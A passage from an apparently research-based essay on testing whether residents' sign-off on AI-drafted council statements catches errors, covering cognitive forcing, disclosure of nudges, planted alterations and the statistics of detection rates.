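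### Making it easier to object

Some residents notice a word they did not say and approve the text anyway. The council could put a button labelled "This is not what I said" beside each sentence, so that objecting takes no more effort than approving.

Choice blindness research suggests that a button for reporting errors achieves little by itself. In a study by Marchant and colleagues, students could click a button to say that they had chosen the other face, but few did so after a swap when the researcher seemed competent. More did so when he seemed unreliable, and guided interviews have increased detection in other studies. People therefore seem to need a reason to doubt a text as well as a way to say so.

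The button's label would also need careful wording. A resident who opposes the limit could truthfully press "This is not what I said" beside a sentence that accurately describes what most of her neighbours would accept. The council would learn more from "This goes further than I would" and "This leaves out my condition", but these labels would also suggest complaints that some residents had not thought of.

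For residents who agree out of habit, the best supported option is the one that survey researchers recommend, a choice between two opposed wordings. The council could show these two sentences in random order, without revealing which one came from the draft:

> Most of us would accept a 20 mph limit near schools only if the council reviews it after a year.

> Most of us would support a 20 mph limit near schools whether or not the council reviews it.

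Paired wordings also help people notice a difference, because the sentences make it explicit. If 12 of the 40 residents see the difference and choose the first sentence, and the other 28 pick at random, the first sentence would win by about 26 to 14. But the residents who don't see the difference may not pick at random, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments tended to prefer firmer prose even when it exaggerated their views. None of the experiments above tested paired wordings on a group statement, and the convener would still have to decide which phrases to present in pairs.

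### Thinking before seeing the draft

Anchoring needs a different remedy, because a resident who has already adjusted her view to match the draft will find nothing wrong with it. Designers of AI tools have borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses make doctors reconsider before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think about an AI's advice before accepting it. The 199 participants, all online workers, looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. In some versions of the task, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, participants had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or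 make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

Participants followed wrong advice less often in the forcing versions than in those that showed the advice immediately, but they still sometimes followed it when they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited the most.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

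*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to approving a draft. Its 214 participants reviewed AI-written documents, such as tidied council minutes, together with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five plans contained an error that carried over into the document. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to imagine what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

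Neither kind of question significantly reduced reliance on faulty drafts compared with the control group. The only significant difference was between the two kinds of question, although the paper's abstract presents the question about assumptions as the most effective. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, those asked about assumptions gave less accurate feedback than the control group, which contradicts the unadjusted ranking. Participants rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce their errors.

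The most useful way to make members check a group statement is to have them write down their own views first. This at least gives them a record to compare with the draft, which a compulsory 30-second wait does not.

### Telling people how the draft steers them

The convener could also tell members about anything in the process that pushes them towards approval, such as a form that counts silence as consent, or a draft that the system chose because a model predicted it would be popular. The convener might hope that telling members would free them from the influence.

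The best evidence on such disclosure comes from research on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything or paying them. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications covering 15,855 participants and found that nudges with a disclosure changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. The philosopher Luc Bovens had suggested that nudges "work best in the dark".

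The small advantage may not be real. It disappeared in the studies that also had a group without any nudge, and two of three corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, while the third raised it. But nothing in the analysis suggests that disclosure weakens a nudge. About 88% of the results concern defaults, so the finding applies better to a pre-ticked "approve" box than to the wording of a sentence. Only two studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey.

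Röttger and colleagues found much the same with wording, as their warnings about AI exaggeration did not change how much writers edited. The council should still tell residents honestly how it produced the draft, but it should not treat this disclosure as a correction or assume that residents who read it before approving were not influenced by the draft. If the council is worried about a pre-ticked box, it can remove the tick.

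### What checking costs

Tao and colleagues' participants took a median of about two minutes to make eight decisions by clicking, and five minutes when they also had to give reasons, excluding students who accepted everything. For 40 residents, the extra three minutes each would add up to two hours. The council could cut this by asking each resident for reasons on only two of the eight sentences, chosen at random. Each sentence would still get reasons from ten people, and each resident would spend about 45 seconds longer than with clicking alone. Shorter tasks should also reduce the fatigue that leads to answers like "not really necessary", which some students gave for every flawed suggestion.

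Careful readers also object to sound text. Students who gave reasons still rejected 14% of the sound suggestions. If residents rejected faithful sentences at that rate, and independently of one another, the chance that a resident would reject at least one of eight would be

1 − 0.86^8 ≈ 0.70

So 70% of residents would object to something in a perfectly faithful statement. That figure is probably too high for a real draft, because students could turn down sound advice as a matter of taste. But a council that promised to rewrite the text after every complaint would never finish, and one that expected complaints might start to ignore them. A council should check whether several objections concern the same phrase.

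Some people will give up if they have to check a text before approving it. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, only one of the 65 students who had to write reasons failed to finish, but they were in a classroom with teaching assistants present, and a resident at home can close the page. Nishimura and colleagues found that better consent procedures in medical research almost never reduced enrolment or satisfaction, which is mildly reassuring. However, *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review in which people with more information and more time to think tended to consent less often. A convener may see a lower approval rate as a drawback of checking, but the lower rate is more accurate if some residents withheld approval because they finally understood the sentence.

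The residents who drop out may be the ones the council most needs to hear from. People who dislike effortful thinking gained least from forcing procedures, and Tao and colleagues warn that written reasons may mainly help those who already know the subject. A resident who writes slowly or is unsure of her English might approve everything to avoid giving reasons, or might not reply at all. The council should accept objections without reasons and report how many people opened the form but did not finish it.

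A conversation may suit these residents better than a form. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a study in which teach-back helped emergency patients remember the doctor's instructions, regardless of age and education. It also cites a survey in which only 17% of trainee doctors said they routinely used the method, so even people with good reason to check tend to skip it. A council that can't phone all 40 residents could phone the few who approved without comment and whose original opinions contained an "if".

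## Testing sign-off with deliberately planted alterations

A council could adopt every procedure in the last section and still not know whether its residents would catch an error, because it doesn't know which of the drafts they approved contained one. It can test this directly with a seeded alteration, a change of meaning planted in a text to measure whether readers catch it. The council would give a random group of residents the faithful statement and the rest a copy altered to say "support", then compare what share of each group approves.

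The test produces a detection rate, which is the share of altered texts that readers report as altered, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered texts they report as altered. These two rates determine the likelihood ratio.

No published trial appears to have tested sign-off on AI-drafted group statements by planting alterations. Wu swapped chatbot replies that people had chosen individually, not on behalf of a group. Röttger and colleagues measured how far AI paragraphs drifted from their writers' opinions, but they planted no alterations, and each paragraph was about one person's view. An altered statement would fit easily into the Habermas Machine's protocol, where members already rate, rank and criticise drafts. Tessler and colleagues note that the questions and data from that study are public, so researchers could alter copies of real statements. For now, the evidence comes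 from other fields in which people check material that somebody else prepared.

### Errors planted in manuscripts and medical messages

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither asking reviewers to sign their reports nor hiding who wrote the paper made a difference. This counts against the idea that residents will check a statement more carefully if they have to sign it.

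The *BMJ* ran a larger test, which Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. Each of 607 reviewers received three papers, each with nine major planted errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Training made little difference. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

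Reviewers may notice more than they report. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. A test that counts reported errors would score this reviewer as missing five. A resident who dislikes one clause may also stop after reporting it, so a council should ask her to mark everything she would change.

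Doctors who approve AI-drafted messages are closer to the residents' situation. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. Some therefore edited a draft but left the mistake in it. Three quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

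Human checking can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. A resident faces the same difficulty when a draft leaves out her condition.

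Few of these studies measured false alarms, but *EduPanel* (2026) did. It planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. The table counts agreement with a rating as approval.

| Size of the planted error | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
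|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 1.3 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.5 |
| 4 points | 55% | 2.0 |

Even for the largest errors, an expert's approval only halved the odds that the rating was wrong. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, including when they disagreed with it.

### False threats and planted bugs

Airports test security officers every day by planting false threats. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these false threats, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The target rate was 2.9% of bags. Officers knew that the software was monitoring them. When an officer reported a false threat,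 the system immediately identified it as false, and the officer had to examine the bag again without the added image.

Such a test is useful only if it predicts how people handle real errors. The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items, and the officers found 79% of them. Officers who did better on the false threats also found more of the real items. But scores were higher overall on the false threats, perhaps because some of the projected images look artificial. If a council's planted errors are clumsier than the machine's own, its residents will probably miss more of the machine's errors.

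An officer had to see about 100 false threats before their score was reliable enough for a rough comparison with other officers' scores. A resident may approve only a few statements a year, so the council can test its sign-off as a whole but can't grade individual residents.

Software engineers use planted errors for a different purpose, to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called error seeding. Suppose somebody hides 20 bugs in a program, and the testers find 12 of them along with 30 real bugs. They caught 60% of the planted bugs. If they are equally good at catching real ones, the program had about 50 real bugs, and about 20 have not been found.

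*To Err Is Human* (2025) uses injected mistakes in a similar way to judge an AI program that looks for errors in AI research papers. The program found 60% of 90 injected mistakes. It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. The engineers divided 263 by 0.6 to estimate that those papers contain about 440 mistakes.

A convener who runs many groups could do the same. If the groups objected to 12 of 20 planted omissions and to six real ones, there were probably about ten real omissions, four of which drew no objection. The true number would be higher if the machine's omissions were harder to notice than the planted ones.

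### Why people miss rare errors

Half of the suggestions Tao and colleagues gave their students were flawed, and half of the questions in many experiments on the semantic illusion were distorted. If the council's drafting system works reasonably well, errors will be much rarer than that, and people are worse at finding rare things.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed in laboratory searches that people miss more targets when targets are rare. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Detection can fall even more steeply for very rare items. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game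 found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People who seldom find anything may stop searching sooner, or demand stronger evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 60 people, attributes most misses to drifting attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions habit as a partial explanation, since people who keep answering "absent" may start to press that button too quickly. Residents could develop the same habit with an "approve" button.

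Planting targets can itself improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, which appeared in 10% of 250 displays. In one version, they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer. With this version, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms.

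When students had to look for both a T and an O, this benefit was greater for whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. If this applies to reading, a council that always plants a stronger verb will teach residents to watch the verbs, and they may still overlook a missing condition. Reading a paragraph differs a good deal from searching for a letter, so these results are only a reason for caution. They suggest that the council should plant alterations sparingly and vary them, and that a test in which half of the statements are wrong will make sign-off look more reliable than it is.

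### Setting up the test

The altered sentence about the speed limit changes both the verb and the condition, so if residents objected to it, the council could not tell which change they had noticed. A good test would put each change in a separate copy.

| Version | Sentence in the statement |
|---|---|
| Unaltered control | Most of us would accept a 20 mph limit near schools if it is reviewed after a year. |
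| Reversed claim | Most of us would oppose a 20 mph limit near schools even if it is reviewed after a year. |
| Dropped condition | Most of us would accept a 20 mph limit near schools. |
| Changed strength | Most of us support a 20 mph limit near schools if it is reviewed after a year. |
| Changed emphasis | The control sentence, moved from the opening of the statement to the end, after the worry about Mill Lane. |

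Each participant would read one version, chosen at random, and answer the same sign-off question at the same stage, because the stage determines what the alteration tests. In the Habermas Machine's protocol, an alteration planted in the first draft would test whether members' critiques catch errors, while one planted in the final statement would test only the last vote. The altered copy should read as smoothly as the original. The drafting model could write it, and a person could then check that nothing else had changed.

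After the vote, participants would mark every phrase they wanted to change. People who don't know which version each participant read would judge whether any mark concerned the planted change. Otherwise the council might count an unrelated complaint as a detection, or give credit for an edit that left the error in place, as some of the physicians' edits did.

Residents who approve the version with the changed emphasis haven't necessarily missed an error, so that version needs different treatment. Comparing its approval rate with the control group's would show how much the order of the points affects approval.

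For the other alterations, the council should state a pass mark before it sees any results, because a convener who has invested in the process will be tempted to lower it. One way to choose the mark is to decide how much an approval should reduce the council's doubt. Suppose the council thinks there is a 20% chance that the machine dropped a condition, and wants an approval to cut that to 10%. The odds would have to fall from 0.25 to about 0.11, which takes a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If 97% of people approve the faithful version, no more than 43% may approve the altered one, so at least 57% would have to catch the change. This standard is strict because it treats the whole vote as no stronger evidence than one person's approval. But residents influence one another, so 40 approvals may not be much stronger evidence than a few.

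Debriefing should follow immediately. Participants would see both versions with the change marked, learn why the council planted it, and then vote on the unaltered text. Votes on altered copies would not count.

### What 40 votes can show

Suppose all 40 residents receive an altered statement, and each independently has a 9% chance of reporting the change, the rate at which Wu's participants objected to swapped replies. Suppose also that 3% of people object to a faithful statement, close to the share of unswapped colour photographs that Grassi and colleagues' participants wrongly marked as swapped. These rates come from different tasks, neither of which involved a group statement, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict what residents would do.

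The chance that at least one resident objects to the altered statement is

1 − 0.91^40 ≈ 0.98

About 91% of the residents still approve the altered statement. If the council adopts any statement with at least 80% approval, the altered one will pass more than 99% of the time. The council also cannot treat a single objection as an alarm, because the chance that somebody objects to a faithful statement is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%.

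One approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.91, or about 1.07, in favour of the faithful text. To update a suspicion that the text is altered, the council uses the same ratio the other way up:

0.91 / 0.97 ≈ 0.94

If the prior suspicion is 20%, the odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.23, which lowers the suspicion to about 19%. Learning only that the statement passed the 80% threshold leaves the suspicion at about 20%, because both versions almost always pass.

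The exact number of objections is much more informative. The table shows what a council that started with a 20% suspicion should conclude from each count, if the two rates are right and residents decide independently.

| Objections | Approval rate | Suspicion that the text is altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 95% | 17% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 39% |
| 4 | 90% | 67% |

A 90% approval rate could therefore be evidence against a council's own draft. The council can only know this if it has measured how often people object to faithful statements and to altered ones, and those rates will vary with the subject. If the speed limit is so controversial that 9% of residents would object even to a faithful draft, the suspicion stays at 20% in every row. The calculation also fails if residents object in clusters, as they might when one of them phones the others.

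The council can't measure such low rates with its own residents. If 20 of them read each version, it should expect about two objections to the altered copy and fewer than one to the unaltered one. A study would need about 240 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 9% and 3%. Testing whether residents meet the strict pass mark is easier. If 57% of people catch an alteration, about 11 of 20 readers will report it, leaving little doubt that they noticed something.

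A small test can also give a clear negative result. If 40 people read the altered copy and none objects, the true detection rate is probably above zero, but its 95% upper bound is only 7.2% (a common shortcut, 3/40, gives 7.5%). Even at that bound, more than nine in ten people would approve the altered text. The same bound applies to the false-alarm rate if 40 people read the faithful copy and none objects.

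Conveners could get larger samples by pooling their results. Twelve councils that each tested 40 residents would reach the 480 people needed for two versions, provided they used similar questions and alterations. A single council could instead recruit several hundred people from other towns, ask them to write opinions on speed limits near schools, and plant alterations in statements drafted from those opinions.

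### Objections to planting alterations

The most serious objection is that the test deceives people who came to help. They trust the council to report what they said, and for a few minutes it deliberately misreports them. Some of the journal reviewers in 1998 didn't know they were in a study. The airport's approach is easier to defend, because officers know that the system plants false threats, though not when. A council could tell residents when they sign up that it sometimes plants an error in a draft, always corrects it the same day, and never counts votes on the altered text.

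Telling residents about the planted alterations weakens the test, because people may catch more alterations when they know to look for them, as Vogel's participants did. A general notice weeks earlier should have a smaller effect than Vogel's instructions, but the council should still treat the measured detection rate as an upper limit on what residents would catch without the notice. If forewarned residents miss a dropped condition, unsuspecting ones would very likely miss it too, but the council learns less if forewarned residents catch it, because the notice may have helped them.

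Deceiving people about their own opinions can also change those opinions for a week or more, as it did in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments. The council shouldn't take that risk with a decision it is about to make. It could plant the alteration in a statement about a settled or minor question, or run the test on the people from other towns, who have no vote on this road.

Residents who feel tricked may also trust the next statement less. Some loss of trust might improve their checking, as it seemed to for Marchant and colleagues' students, but it might also produce more false alarms. The council also needs people to come back, and nobody seems to have measured how many members would leave a deliberation after learning that the convener had planted a false statement in it.

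The altered text could also leak. A photograph of a page saying that most residents "would oppose" the 20 mph limit might reach the local newspaper before the debriefing, and a correction would get less attention than the photograph. At the airport, a false threat appears only on one officer's screen and disappears once the officer reports it, whereas an emailed statement can circulate for years. The test is much safer on screens in a single session, with the debriefing before anyone goes home. This also prevents neighbours from comparing copies and discovering the difference themselves.

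A convener who wants to pass can plant errors that anyone would catch. In the airport data, scores became less useful for telling officers apart as the average hit rate approached and passed 90%, and Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images. A council should ask an outside body to choose the alterations, preferably copies of real mistakes by the drafting system, and publish them with the results.

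Catching gross alterations is also almost no evidence that someone will catch subtle ones. The experts checking AI ratings caught nearly twice as many of the largest errors as of the smallest. If residents catch 90% of reversed claims and 10% of dropped conditions, a council that quotes the 50% average would overstate how well its residents catch dropped conditions, the likelier error. Each kind of alteration needs its own pass mark. Since a reversed claim would do the most harm if it leaked, the council could leave it out and test only the subtler changes.

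Most of the ethical objections disappear if the reader is a program. A council could have a second language model compare each draft with the 40 original opinions, and test the model by planting any number of alterations. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers this way, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

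Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system could have scored well by objecting to almost everything. A model might also do better or worse with residents' opinions than with psychology papers. But the result suggests a program could share the readers' tendency to miss omissions. A council that uses one should therefore start by testing it on opinions with a condition removed, and have a person check any opinion containing an "if" against the draft.
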